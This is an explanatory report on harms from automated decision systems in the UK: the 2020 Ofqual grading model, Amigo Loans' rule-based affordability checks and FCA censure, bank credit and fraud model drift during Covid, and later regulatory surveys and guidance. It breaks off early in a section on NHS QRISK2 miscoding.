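Ofqual had good reasons to adjust teachers' grades. Without adjustment, the share of A-levels at A or above would have risen from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7%, compared with a change of about one percentage point the previous year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so unadjusted grades would have put pupils with cautious teachers at a disadvantage. Pupils from other years, who would compete for the same jobs and university places, could have lost out too.

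Some inflation was likely even if every teacher answered accurately, because Ofqual had asked for each pupil's most likely grade. Suppose ten pupils each have a 60% chance of an A and a 40% chance of a B. An accurate teacher would put down an A for all ten, although only about six would earn one.

A model that gives out six As and four Bs gets the totals right. But if the teacher cannot tell the pupils apart and ranks them arbitrarily, the model gets an average of 5.2 individual grades right, compared with six for the teacher. With a perfect ranking, it would get nearly all of them right. Standardising can therefore make national results more accurate while making individual grades less accurate. The effect on individual grades depends on the rankings, which Ofqual's tests assumed were correct.

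Ofqual argued that the model's errors were unbiased. In its tests, predictions that were too high and too low roughly balanced out across schools, and a school's social and ethnic mix had little effect on accuracy. This lack of overall bias matters to a university that compares thousands of applicants, but it does not help a pupil who loses a place because her grade is too low.

Ofqual also found that the model's accuracy was similar to the consistency of ordinary exam marking. But the model limited a pupil's grade according to how other pupils had done in earlier years. An examiner who marks too harshly has at least read the pupil's own work, and the pupil can ask for a review.

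Ofqual accepted that grading pupils too low would do more harm than grading them too high, because they needed their grades to move on to the next stage of their lives. It still kept national results close to those of earlier years, as the education secretary had directed. That was a reasonable aim, but the method put much of the burden on strong pupils at schools with weak records, and the appeals system gave them little chance to prove their ability.

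### Grades and university places afterwards

The withdrawal restored the grade inflation that Ofqual had tried to prevent. At least 37.7% of A-level grades in England were A or above, because pupils kept any calculated grade that was higher than their teacher's. Schools' grades also still differed in how generous they were.

Many pupils now met university offer conditions that they had missed a few days earlier. The government lifted its cap on the number of students that English universities could admit, but some courses were already full, and universities asked some applicants to wait until 2021. The government cancelled exams again in 2021, and teachers decided the grades without a national model to adjust them.

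## Amigo Loans: automated approval of unaffordable lending

Amigo Loans lent to people with poor credit histories if a friend or relative agreed to pay when the borrower could not. In February 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK lenders, publicly censured the firm for failing to check properly whether borrowers and guarantors could afford its loans. The censure covers November 2018 to March 2020, when Amigo made nearly 220,000 loans and approved about half of its borrowers without any human contact.

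The software applied rules written by Amigo's engineers and used no machine learning. Its main fault was the design of its checks, which did more to protect Amigo's money than its customers. Some of the data behind the checks also went out of date, but this probably mattered much less.

### Credit risk and affordability

Amigo typically lent £2,000 to £10,000 for one to five years at an annual rate of 49.9%, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2023). At that rate, a £4,000 loan over three years costs about £195 a month and £7,000 in total. The guarantor, usually someone with a better credit record, had to make any payment the borrower missed.

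Credit risk is the risk that the lender will not get its money back, while affordability is whether the borrower can repay without hardship. Someone who pays every instalment on time but falls behind with the rent to do so is a good credit risk, even though the loan is unaffordable. The FCA's *Assessing creditworthiness in consumer credit* (2018) requires lenders to consider both. According to the paper, most lenders have a strong commercial reason to assess credit risk, but may have less reason to assess affordability if struggling customers are still profitable.

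Guarantors widen this gap, because the lender loses nothing if the borrower runs out of money and the guarantor pays. Amigo examined guarantors' credit histories in detail, but until November 2019 it judged whether borrowers could afford a loan solely from a budget they filled in themselves.

Affordability is also harder to measure. The FCA accepts that no established measure can predict it with certainty, and that an affordable loan can become unaffordable if the borrower's circumstances change. It therefore expects lenders to avoid loans they can foresee will be unaffordable, but not to avoid every loan that goes wrong.

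### How Amigo processed an application

Applicants began by entering their income and spending in an online form. A banner at the bottom of the page was red if the figures made the loan unaffordable and turned green once the figures would pass. Applicants could keep changing their answers until they submitted the form. Amigo knew that this could lead people to understate their spending, but it did not remove the feature until April 2020.

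The software then rejected anyone who lived abroad, was under 18 or over 75, or was bankrupt or in certain debt arrangements. It applied one main test to everyone else:

income > spending + monthly cost of the Amigo loan + buffer

The buffer was an allowance for unexpected costs. The form had no questions about healthcare, car maintenance or household essentials other than food, so the spending figure could be too low even if the applicant answered honestly.

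Amigo then checked income, but for the lower-risk customers who made up about 90% of its loan book, it verified only that they earned enough to pass the test, not the full amount they had declared. It looked first at a confidence score from a credit reference agency, which compared the income with a year of current account data. Amigo accepted scores of 4 or more. The FCA considered only an 8 or 9 to be good evidence of the applicant's own income, because even a 7 could include a partner's earnings. About half of all borrowers, 108,832 people, got loans on scores of 4 to 7 without an agent testing the data.

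If a lower-risk applicant scored below 4, the software compared their declared salary with the national average for their job and accepted any figure less than 20% above that average. Someone earning £20,000 in a job with an average salary of £25,000 could declare £29,000 and pass. Amigo asked for payslips or bank statements only if the applicant failed this check too.

The software compared household spending with averages from the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Applicants who entered less than 80% of the average had to choose a reason from a drop-down menu, and the software usually accepted it without involving an agent. If an applicant entered nothing for food, the software used £88 a month, which was 66% of the ONS average of £133.90. An applicant who had entered £88 should have had to give a reason. The software allowed for children when it checked food costs, but not when it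 checked any other household bill.

When an application failed the main test, the software could pass it to an agent, who would look for a smaller or longer loan that the applicant could afford.

### Agents who earned more by approving loans

Amigo called these staff pay-out agents. They dealt with the problems that the software flagged and reviewed every loan before Amigo paid it out. But about 40 agents approved around 12,800 loans a month, or roughly 15 per agent every working day, not counting the applications they turned down.

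The agents were entry-level staff with about three weeks of initial training, and turnover was high. They worked through individual flags and did not generally look at an applicant's circumstances as a whole. On-screen prompts encouraged them to find a way to lend. The flags were also inconsistent. One for applicants who claimed to spend nothing on travel was missing in four separate months of 2019.

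Until around mid-2019, a large part of agents' pay depended on how they ranked against their targets and their colleagues, and the number of loans paid out counted heavily in the ranking. An agent who spent half an hour questioning a doubtful budget could lose money, especially if they then refused the loan. Agents might therefore distrust the software's answer and still have a financial reason to accept it, which is a different problem from the automation bias covered in a later section.

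The FCA had warned lenders about such schemes. Its *Staff incentives, remuneration and performance management in consumer credit firms* lists volume-based pay, largely variable pay and payments for reaching targets as features that can increase the risk to consumers. FCA Handbook guidance dated 1 October 2018, a month before the censure period began, covers the approval and regular review of pay arrangements by senior managers or a suitable committee.

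One of the FCA's case studies describes a woman who applied for £4,000 in July 2019. She worked part-time and received benefits, and her guarantor was an unemployed parent. She told Amigo she needed the money for arrears on her car insurance, council tax and water bills after leaving an abusive partner. Her budget failed the test, so Amigo reduced the loan to £3,750, which lowered the monthly payment by only about £12. She fell behind on the second payment and made only two reduced payments. When the FCA reviewed her file, she owed £4,765.

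### The harm to borrowers and guarantors

Amigo asked one in four guarantors to make a payment at some point during the loan, and guarantors made 10% of all payments. These figures do not by themselves prove that the lending was unaffordable, because guarantor loans are designed for risky borrowers, some of whom will lose their jobs after passing a sound check. The FCA did not publish equivalent figures for other guarantor lenders. But guarantors had less reason to expect to have to pay than Amigo's figures suggest, because Amigo promised on its website to "make sure the repayments are affordable" for the borrower.

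Top-ups made up 41% of the loans. A top-up is a new loan that pays off the borrower's existing one and provides extra cash. Most borrowers became eligible after three monthly payments, and Amigo told them so by text or email. One man took out seven loans in 20 months, four of them for £10,000. Most of the fifth loan went on paying off the fourth, leaving him with only about £500. The FCA found that borrowers who topped up within six months were more likely to fall into arrears or default.

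Amigo identified only 1.11% of its customers as vulnerable when it lent to them, even though many relied on benefits and about a quarter of the loans were for paying off other debts. The software checked for only one sign of vulnerability, incapacity benefit. An agent then recorded the customer as vulnerable only if the benefit was for a mental health condition that might affect how they understood or managed the loan.

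The FCA reviewed 37 loan files and found possible signs of vulnerability that Amigo had not identified in 25 of them. In 22 of those cases, the customer later fell into arrears or defaulted. The FCA did not choose the files at random, so the proportions may not hold for Amigo's customers in general. It concluded that widespread harm was likely but did not estimate how many of the loans were unaffordable.

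### Why early guarantor payments looked stable

Amigo monitored its lending by tracking guarantors' payments during the first six months of a loan. It found that these payments stayed fairly constant and concluded that its affordability checks were adequate. It attributed arrears after six months to a change in the borrower's circumstances.

By this reasoning, later arrears could never count as evidence against the checks. Yet people can often keep up with an unaffordable loan for a while. Suppose a borrower has understated her spending by £100 a month and covers the gap with a credit card that has £600 of credit left. She will pay Amigo on time for six months and then run out of money, although her circumstances haven't changed. Debt Camel's *Amigo Scheme*, a debt adviser's account of the case, describes many borrowers as desperate to protect their guarantors, which gave them a further reason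 to keep paying.

Top-ups could hide the problem for longer because they closed the old loan before it had time to fail. The man with seven loans made two payments on the fifth before Amigo replaced it with a sixth. The fifth loan therefore ended with no arrears and no guarantor payments, but he missed the first payment on the sixth.

Amigo also measured guarantors' payments as a share of all payments each month. This figure did not account for top-ups, and Amigo appears to have counted a guarantor's repayment of a whole loan as a single payment. Both measures could show who paid Amigo, but not whether a borrower had gone without food or taken on more debt to pay. The board asked for a specific measure of affordability risk after an internal review in September 2019, but Amigo did not develop one.

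In November 2019 the FCA told Amigo that more guarantors were having to pay, and asked it to find out whether its affordability checks were the cause. Amigo relied on the stable early figures instead of reviewing the checks.

Amigo had also been reassured by its low number of complaints in earlier years, and by how few the Financial Ombudsman Service had upheld. By April 2019, complaints to the ombudsman had tripled. In January 2020 Amigo began to defend complaints if its budget calculator had passed the loan, even when the customer had evidence that the original information was wrong or incomplete. Amigo was using the result of the affordability check as proof that the check had worked. The share of complaints that Amigo itself upheld fell to 2%. Debt Camel reports that Amigo was losing 88% of its cases at the ombudsman.

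Reading some files was much more informative. Amigo's compliance staff reviewed ten files in September 2019 and found that agents had failed to query important information in eight. The FCA reviewed 15 the following spring and found inadequate checks on the borrower or guarantor in 11. These samples are too small to give a precise failure rate, but unless the reviewers had picked out the worst cases, results this bad would be very unlikely if the problem were rare.

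An earlier case, at the payday lender Wonga, had given a clear warning that frequent repeat lending can be a sign of unaffordable loans. In 2014, soon after it began regulating consumer credit, the FCA asked Wonga how often it lent to the same people again. The answers suggested that Wonga was not properly checking whether customers could keep up their repayments, according to the FCA's *Wonga to make major changes to affordability criteria following discussions with the FCA*. Wonga agreed to write off the loans of about 330,000 customers who were more than 30 days in arrears. Another 45,000 with shorter arrears had to repay what they had borrowed, but without interest or charges. The FCA also made Wonga appoint an independent expert to monitor its new lending decision system, a check that Amigo's software did not have.

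### Separating the causes

The most important fault was that Amigo tested for the wrong thing. It saw affordability as partly a matter of choice, since customers could cut other spending to pay for a loan. People do economise to repay debts, and a very strict test would deny credit to some who could manage. But Amigo's form already left out some essential costs, and its agents could explore further cuts with applicants whose budgets failed.

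Amigo's second fault was failing to revise its rules when regulation changed. From 1 November 2018, the FCA's rules explicitly required lenders to consider whether repayments would significantly damage the customer's wider finances. Amigo reviewed its processes beforehand, decided that it already complied and made very few changes. This was not model drift, because borrowers had not changed. The FCA described the new rules as a clarification of existing ones, so Amigo's checks may have been inadequate for years before the period covered by the censure.

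The outdated spending data is the closest this case comes to model drift. Amigo did not update its ONS averages each year from at least 2016 until 2020, and the FCA found it using 2013 figures for loans made in 2018 and 2019. Because of inflation, applicants had to explain their spending only when it fell below about 75% of the current average, instead of the intended 80%. (The notice gives the new threshold as 74% to 76% "below" the average, but this appears to be a slip for "of".) Fresh data would mainly have made more applicants choose a reason from the drop-down menu, and the software usually accepted whatever they chose.

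Amigo changed its lending process by reducing human contact with borrowers. Its agents had once spoken to all borrowers and assessed affordability manually. Automation let the firm lend faster and treat applications more consistently, which the FCA recognised could benefit customers. But it also removed many conversations in which a borrower might have mentioned a third child or an uncertain job. A review that Amigo commissioned found that agents were asking fewer questions about anomalies.

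I doubt that bringing back the phone calls would have been enough. The woman who had left an abusive partner spoke to Amigo and explained why she was in arrears, but the firm still lent to her. The FCA did not compare manually assessed loans with automated ones, so we don't know how much protection the older process gave.

Amigo made some improvements before it stopped lending. In July 2019 it raised the minimum number of payments before a top-up from three to six in some cases. In November 2019 it introduced eight rules based on borrowers' recent credit records, and declined anyone rated red or amber under them. The rules covered only six months of bad debts, although the firm's external auditors had recommended twelve.

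Amigo commissioned several external reviews, but none examined the rules in its software. The FCA could not establish who was responsible for making sure the software followed the firm's lending policy. Amigo's rules were much simpler than the lenders' machine-learning models covered in the next section, which can be hard even for experts to inspect. A careful reader could have spotted the £88 food allowance or the low income threshold without any data on how the loans turned out.

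### The penalty and the compensation

The FCA calculated a penalty of 15% of Amigo's £405 million revenue for the period. It raised this by 20%, to £72.9 million, for aggravating factors, including the firm's negligent deletion of former employees' email accounts during the investigation. The FCA then reduced the penalty to nil because paying it would have threatened Amigo's solvency and the money for customers' compensation. The parent company, Amigo Holdings, accepted the findings in its *Conclusion of Enforcement Action* (2023), in which its chief executive apologised and the company noted that its entire board had changed since 2020.

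Amigo could not afford to compensate everyone in full, so it proposed a scheme of arrangement, a court-approved deal in which creditors accept less than they are owed. The High Court rejected the first version in 2021. The FCA had called it inherently unfair because customers would bear too much of the cost compared with shareholders and bondholders. The court approved a second version in May 2022. Trower (2022) gave the reasons and Amigo's forecasts in *In the matter of ALL Scheme Ltd*.

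| Outcome | Compensation per £1 owed |
|---|---|
| First scheme, rejected in 2021 | about 10p |
| Second scheme, if Amigo raised new capital and resumed lending | 41p |
| Second scheme, if Amigo closed | 33p to 37p |
| Administration, with no scheme | 31p |
| Actual payment by 2025 | 18.51p |

Amigo failed to raise the capital and began to wind down in March 2023. The scheme still paid out about £108 million, more than the £95 million minimum that Amigo had estimated would be available if it closed, according to ALL Scheme Ltd's *Joint Scheme Supervisors' final progress report* (2025). Customers received only 18.51p in the pound because they were owed far more than Amigo had forecast. A £108 million payout at that rate implies successful claims of roughly £585 million, whereas Amigo had estimated its liabilities at £347.5 million. Administration would presumably have paid less than 31p in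 the pound for the same reason.

About 36,000 customers also received full refunds of certain recent payments, mostly those they had made after complaining. These refunds totalled £85.9 million. A borrower who did not get such a refund received about £555 on a successful claim for £3,000.

According to Debt Camel, Amigo deducted any payments the guarantor had made from the borrower's compensation, and refunded the guarantor only if they had made their own claim. If the guarantor had not claimed, nobody got that money back. This became clear in October 2023, almost a year after the deadline for claims.

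## Bank credit and fraud models: the Covid shock and blocked accounts

In August 2020, about 35% of the banks in a Bank of England survey said Covid had made their machine-learning models perform worse. This is the clearest UK evidence of model drift in finance, and it concerns models that learn from data, unlike Amigo's fixed rules. But the survey did not measure harm to borrowers, and no published UK case appears to show that drift in a machine-learning credit model caused wrongful refusals.

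Fraud-detection software harms customers more visibly, by delaying payments and blocking accounts. Drift can add to its false alarms, but there would be many anyway because fraud is rare.

### What the banks reported

Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, report the results of a voluntary survey for 26 banks, 17 of them British and nine foreign banks operating in the UK. Six insurers also replied, but the researchers left them out because six were too few to represent the insurance industry. The 26 banks held about 88% of all UK bank assets and included every bank in the regulator's top category, but few smaller ones.

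The Bank asked each bank how Covid had affected its existing machine-learning and data science applications. Banks rated issues including model performance, staffing and the number of loan applications on a scale from a large negative effect to a large positive one. About nine banks (35%) reported a negative effect on model performance.

The question covered all of a bank's applications together, so the nine banks may have had trouble with credit models, fraud models or software that sorts customer enquiries. Some of the affected models may have been conventional statistical ones. Bholat and colleagues caution that the answers do not show how much the problems affected a bank's operations or finances.

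The banks also had limited evidence in August 2020, five months after the first lockdown began. If a model predicted whether a borrower would default within a year, no bank could yet compare its predictions with a full year of results for anyone who had applied since then. Banks presumably relied on early signs, such as unusual inputs or a change in missed payments. The 35% could therefore be too low if some failures had not yet come to light, or too high if some banks were worried by unusual data that did not make their predictions worse.

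Bholat and colleagues think the likely cause was economic upheaval, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance (lenders letting borrowers pause or reduce payments). They note that traditional models also needed recalibrating, so the problem was not limited to machine learning. They conclude that Covid caused both data drift and concept drift, although banks were not asked in the survey to distinguish between the two.

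Despite this experience, half of the banks said machine learning and data science had become more important to their future operations, and none said they had become less important. About 35% had become more willing to take on machine-learning projects, the same share that reported worse performance.

### How the pandemic could mislead a credit model

A missed payment is normally a strong sign that a borrower will default. During the pandemic, lenders let borrowers take payment holidays and usually did not record the paused payments as missed. Some people in serious difficulty therefore had credit records that looked the same as those of people who had no trouble paying.

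In an invented group of 1,000 borrowers before Covid, 100 have missed a payment and 30% of those go on to default, compared with 2% of the other 900. During Covid, 60 of the 100 take a payment holiday instead of missing a payment, but they are just as likely to default once it ends.

| | Before Covid | With payment holidays |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers with no missed payments | 900 | 960 |
| Defaults the model predicts among them | 18 | 19 |
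| Defaults that happen among them | 18 | 36 |
| Actual default rate | 2% | 3.75% |

The model now predicts only about half of the defaults among people with clean records. This is concept drift, but the inputs have also changed, with the share of borrowers with a missed payment falling from 10% to 4%. A bank that monitored only its inputs would see this fall, and its borrowers would appear to have become safer.

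State support caused the opposite error. Under the furlough scheme, the government paid most of the wages of employees whose employers had no work for them. A model trained on earlier years would treat a sudden fall in earnings as a warning of default. If 20% of people with such a fall used to default, and support cut that to 5%, the model would predict four times as many defaults in this group as occurred. Lenders would turn away people who could have repaid, or charge them too much.

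These two errors could partly cancel out in a bank's total. The bank might predict the right number of defaults overall while lending too freely to people on payment holidays and refusing furloughed workers who were good risks. Checking calibration separately for each group would reveal this, provided the bank knew who was on furlough and who had taken a payment holiday.

Spending patterns changed too. Somebody who had stopped commuting and eating out would seem to have more money to spare, but might need it again when offices reopened. If a customer who had always shopped in person suddenly placed several large orders online, a fraud model might flag the orders as signs of a stolen card.

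Some types of model predict poorly in conditions absent from their training data. Gradient boosting was the most common type of model in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), making up 32% of reported AI uses. It usually combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by earlier ones. A tree sorts cases into groups and gives every case in a group the same value, so it cannot extend a trend beyond its training data. If the largest monthly fall in income in that data was 40%, a customer whose income falls by 80% gets much the same score as one whose income falls by 40%. A simple linear formula would extend the trend, though not necessarily correctly.

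### Repairs, and the missing evidence on borrowers

Banks had to recalibrate their models. In the example, a lender could raise its prediction for people with clean records from 2% to 3.75%. This would correct the total, but it would overstate the risk for the 900 people who had never been in difficulty and still understate it for the 60 on payment holidays. To tell the two groups apart, the lender would need other information, such as recent bank statements or a direct question about payment holidays.

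Retraining on data from the pandemic can cause the opposite error. A model trained while the state was paying people's wages could learn that losing work has little effect on whether they repay, and would then predict too few defaults after the furlough scheme ended in September 2021. The Bank of England recommended more continuous monitoring and validation instead of testing at fixed points. This would help lenders notice each change, although they would still have to wait to see whether loans were repaid.

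Drift in credit scores could not have caused refusals of Bounce Back Loans, because lenders did not assess applicants' creditworthiness. The government guaranteed these loans in full, and small businesses made more than 1.6 million applications for them between March and October 2020. Bholat and colleagues report that banks later used machine learning to find the riskier loans among those they had made.

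For other loans, the Bank did not ask how many people lenders had wrongly refused, overcharged or lent too much. The survey shows that models got worse, but not that any particular borrower suffered as a result. The lack of published cases is only weak evidence that no one was harmed, because lenders do not find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Lenders may also tighten their criteria on purpose in a downturn, so a rise in refusals would not prove that a model had drifted.

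A lender could estimate the harm by rerunning its spring 2020 applications through a corrected model and counting the decisions that changed. It could then use credit reference data to check whether the people it had refused repaid loans from other lenders. This would miss anyone who could not borrow elsewhere, but it would be much more informative than asking banks whether performance had suffered.

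### Why most fraud flags are wrong

Suppose a bank processes a million payments, of which 500 are fraudulent. Its software flags 90% of the frauds and leaves 99.5% of the genuine payments alone. The first column below gives the result. In the second, customers change their habits and the software leaves only 99% of genuine payments alone. In the third, a better model cuts the original number of false alarms by 70%.

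| | Original model | After habits change | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Genuine payments flagged | 4,998 | 9,995 | 1,499 |
| Precision | 8% | 4% | 23% |

The original model is accurate by most standards, yet it flags 11 genuine payments for every fraudulent one. Genuine payments outnumber fraudulent ones by about 2,000 to 1, so even a tiny error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are frauds.

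A small amount of drift can therefore affect many people. In the second column, overall accuracy drops only from 99.5% to 99%, but the number of customers with a wrongly flagged payment doubles. A bank that tracked accuracy alone might not investigate. The number of flags, which also nearly doubles, would be a much clearer warning.

The 70% reduction in the third column comes from a real but slightly different example. Bholat and colleagues report that a large UK bank used machine learning to cut false positives in its money-laundering checks by that much. They count an alert as false if the bank does not then report the activity as suspicious. An alert can therefore count as correct just because the bank's staff were suspicious too. DWP's test of its Universal Credit advances model had a similar weakness.

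The checks can be worthwhile even when precision is low. If the average fraud in the example costs £1,000, the original model prevents £450,000 of losses, or about £90 for each genuine payment it interrupts. Most people would accept a two-minute phone call in return for that. But a customer who misses a house purchase, or cannot pay staff for a fortnight, loses far more than £90. The system's benefit therefore depends heavily on how quickly the bank clears genuine payments it has flagged.

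### Blocked payments and fraud markers

Banks have good reasons to let software stop a payment before anyone has looked at it. Stolen money can pass through several accounts within minutes, so a human reviewer would often be too late. The law also requires banks to look for money laundering, and since October 2024 they have had to refund most customers who are tricked into sending money to a fraudster.

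The same laws can make a mistake harder to challenge. A bank that suspects money laundering must report it to the National Crime Agency, and its staff can commit an offence if they tip off the customer. An innocent customer may therefore have their account frozen and be unable to get an explanation from the bank.

Customers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial firms free of charge. The ombudsman generally accepts that banks are entitled to use automated checks and that these will sometimes stop genuine payments, so it does not treat a false alarm as a mistake in itself. It looks at whether the bank had a legitimate reason for the check and then dealt with the customer promptly and fairly. A bank that released a payment after one call would usually have done nothing wrong, but one that ignored the customer's evidence for weeks might have to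 pay compensation.

This is a sensible way to judge individual complaints. If every false alarm counted as an error, the bank in the example would be at fault 11 times for each fraud it caught, and it would have little choice but to check far fewer payments. But nobody can tell from a single complaint whether a bank has set its threshold badly or its model has drifted. A customer whose payment is stopped and quickly released would get the same decision on a complaint whether the bank flagged 5,000 genuine payments that month or 10,000. Only the bank, or a regulator with access to its figures, can see how many it flagged.

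A fraud marker can harm a customer for much longer than a blocked payment. Banks record suspected fraudsters in a database run by Cifas, a fraud-prevention organisation, and other members check it when someone applies for an account or a loan. A marker for misusing an account normally lasts six years. Members are not supposed to refuse an applicant solely because of a marker, but having one can still make it very hard to open a bank account or get a mortgage.

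The standard of evidence for recording a marker is correspondingly higher. The bank should have clear evidence of fraud, rather than just suspicion, and it should be strong enough for the bank to report the customer to the police with confidence. Suppose a student lets a friend receive £2,000 through her account, and the money turns out to be stolen. Software can detect that the money arrived and left within an hour, which may justify blocking the account. But the bank has to ask her whether she knew where the money came from, which the software cannot detect, and consider her answer before recording a marker.

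A wrong fraud marker also spreads one bank's error to others. Another lender's software may treat the marker as a sign of risk and refuse a good customer, even if its model is accurate. Monitoring that model for drift would not find the problem, because the false information is in the shared database.

### How far UK finance has automated its decisions

The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, for their 2024 report. Three-quarters of the firms were using AI, and a third were using it to detect fraud. Of all the AI uses, 55% involved some automated decision-making. In about a quarter of those, the system could make a range of decisions alone but was meant to involve a human in critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

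These percentages count uses of AI, not decisions or customers, so a model that screens millions of card payments counts the same as a tool that sorts job applications at head office. Even if few uses are autonomous, they could therefore make a large share of the decisions that affect the public. The firms rated 16% of their AI uses as highly material, meaning important to their business or finances. These were most common in general insurance, risk and compliance, and retail banking.

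In the 2024 survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. The Bank of England attributes the partial understanding largely to models bought from other companies, which made up a third of all uses. A lender that does not know what data a supplier used to train a model will find it hard to tell whether its own applicants differ from the people in that data.

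Bought-in models can also make errors harder for customers to avoid. Bholat and colleagues warned in 2020 that several banks might rely on the same supplier's model, and found that smaller banks had increased their use of outside models during the pandemic. They were concerned about the stability of the financial system, but if a shared model drifted, an applicant wrongly refused by one bank could also be refused by the next.

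The two regulators published a successor, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that took part, 86% were using AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that this figure is not strictly comparable with the 75% in 2024, because the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed. Most of the detailed results come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey.

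Of those firms, 80% had deployed AI agents, which can carry out a task over several steps. Most of the agents supported decisions that humans made and carried out. Only 2% of firms, or about two out of 105, reported agents with broad autonomy. This figure is not comparable with the 2% in 2024, which was a share of AI uses. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), fewer than 10% of firms had or planned agents that would approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or start payments. These figures reveal little about credit scores and fraud flags, because older kinds of model can refuse a loan or block a payment without being agents.

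More worryingly, the survey found that firms had stronger controls before deploying a system than afterwards. Human approval and supplier checks were widespread, but ongoing monitoring and periodic review were significantly less common. Checks before launch can find design defects but not drift that happens later.

Reliance on suppliers has also grown. Outside companies provided 39% of AI systems and 53% of the highly material ones. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding to oversee systems they had built, but only 24% did so for systems they had bought. For highly material systems from outside suppliers, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms, according to Legal 500, though a contract that makes a supplier pay for a failure does not ensure that anyone detects it.

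### The Treasury Committee's criticism

On 20 January 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury of exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. Their report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), criticised a "wait-and-see" approach to the risks of AI. SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms* (2026) lists opaque decisions and the exclusion of disadvantaged customers among the harms the committee feared.

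The committee wanted the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests designed for AI. It also told the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI. BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* adds that the guidance was to cover how far senior managers should understand the systems they are responsible for. Investment International's *Treasury Select Committee warns financial system not prepared for major AI-related incident* reports that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, did not feel confident that the financial system was ready for a major AI incident.

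A stress test for a credit model might simulate a sharp rise in unemployment and count how many more applicants the model refuses. Before 2020, hardly anyone would have thought to add furlough and payment holidays to that scenario, so the test would probably have missed the errors they caused. It could still have shown whether a bank would notice that its predictions were failing, and whether it had another way to decide applications in the meantime.

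The FCA had argued that its rules were already flexible enough. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* gives the example of the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The duty applies whether a person, a fixed rule or a machine-learning model makes the decision, so the FCA can act without first defining AI. But firms have to work out for themselves how much testing and monitoring a good outcome requires.

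The Bank replied to the Treasury Committee in a letter dated 16 March, and the committee published the formal responses to its report on 16 April, according to its inquiry page, *AI in financial services* (2025). The FCA made its main concession in March, when it promised to publish examples of good and poor practice.

### The Mills Review and the FCA's guidance

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. The FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) on 6 July. It drew on a survey of more than 5,000 consumers, focus groups, responses from industry and consumer groups, and a comparison with other countries. One in five UK adults were already open to letting AI make financial decisions for them.

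The Mills Review was mostly about a future in which customers may hand over decisions to AI agents, and much less about the credit and fraud models that banks already use. According to CMS's *The Mills Review*, the review considered current regulation broadly sound but likely to come under strain as AI gains more autonomy. One of its seven recommendations was to monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the rules accordingly. By October the FCA was acting on six of the seven. The other was to create a public AI service to help people manage their money, which the FCA declined to do, choosing to build on existing work instead.

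The FCA published the guidance on 19 October 2026, more than two months before the committee's deadline, and last updated the page, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 1 December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice* (2026) counts 20 short case studies and notes that the guidance creates no new requirements. The guidance covers both of the committee's subjects, consumer protection and the responsibility of senior managers. But its examples are illustrative, so they give firms less certainty than a detailed account of what the rules require would have.

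Several of the examples are directly relevant to drift. The FCA expects firms to monitor customer outcomes after launch and to test them across different kinds of customer. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that some firms had failed to adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes others that had accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them, and some that had deployed AI before deciding who was responsible for it. Staff at these firms had no clear way to escalate problems.

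The FCA does not want new powers over AI for now. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Treasury Committee on 13 October that the priority was to make full use of the powers it already has. The FCA has also confirmed that its existing rules on reporting major incidents will cover significant AI failures and near misses. Those rules could cover a credit model that wrongly refused thousands of people, but the lender would have to notice the problem before it could report it.

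## NHS risk calculators: patients misclassified by software

GPs use a risk score to help decide whether to offer a healthy patient drugs that prevent heart attacks. From 2009 to 2016, one of the UK's main GP record systems gave some patients the wrong score because it misread the codes in their records. Almost 300,000 people needed a review. In February 2021 the NHS advised some healthy young women to stay at home, partly because a Covid risk model used data that wrongly recorded them as having diabetes.

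Both were conventional statistical formulas that researchers had already published. The faults were in the data that software fed into them, so these were design defects, not drift. No published figures show how many patients either fault harmed. Separately, heart-risk formulas have drifted because heart disease has become less common.

### What QRISK2 predicts

QRISK2 estimates the chance that someone without heart disease will have a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Its developers published the first QRISK formula in 2007. QRISK2 followed in 2008 and took account of ethnicity and conditions such as type 2 diabetes and rheumatoid arthritis, according to GPnotebook's *QRISK*.

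The score matters most near a treatment threshold. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for the NHS, recommends offering statins, which lower cholesterol, to people whose risk is above 10% if lifestyle changes are not enough. Until 2014 the threshold was 20%. At the time of the SystmOne error, a score above 20% was also a reason to treat mildly raised blood pressure with drugs. Doctors are supposed to use their own judgement as well, but they cannot tell by examining someone whether the person's risk is 8% or 10%.

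### How the software misread patients' records

GP software stores each diagnosis as a code. TPP, which makes the SystmOne record system, added a QRISK2 calculator developed by another firm, ClinRisk. The calculator used Read 2 codes and SystmOne used CTV3 codes, so the software had to translate between them. TPP said that the tool lacked some codes even before it was added to SystmOne, and that translation errors made the problem worse (*QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected*, Digital Health, 2016).

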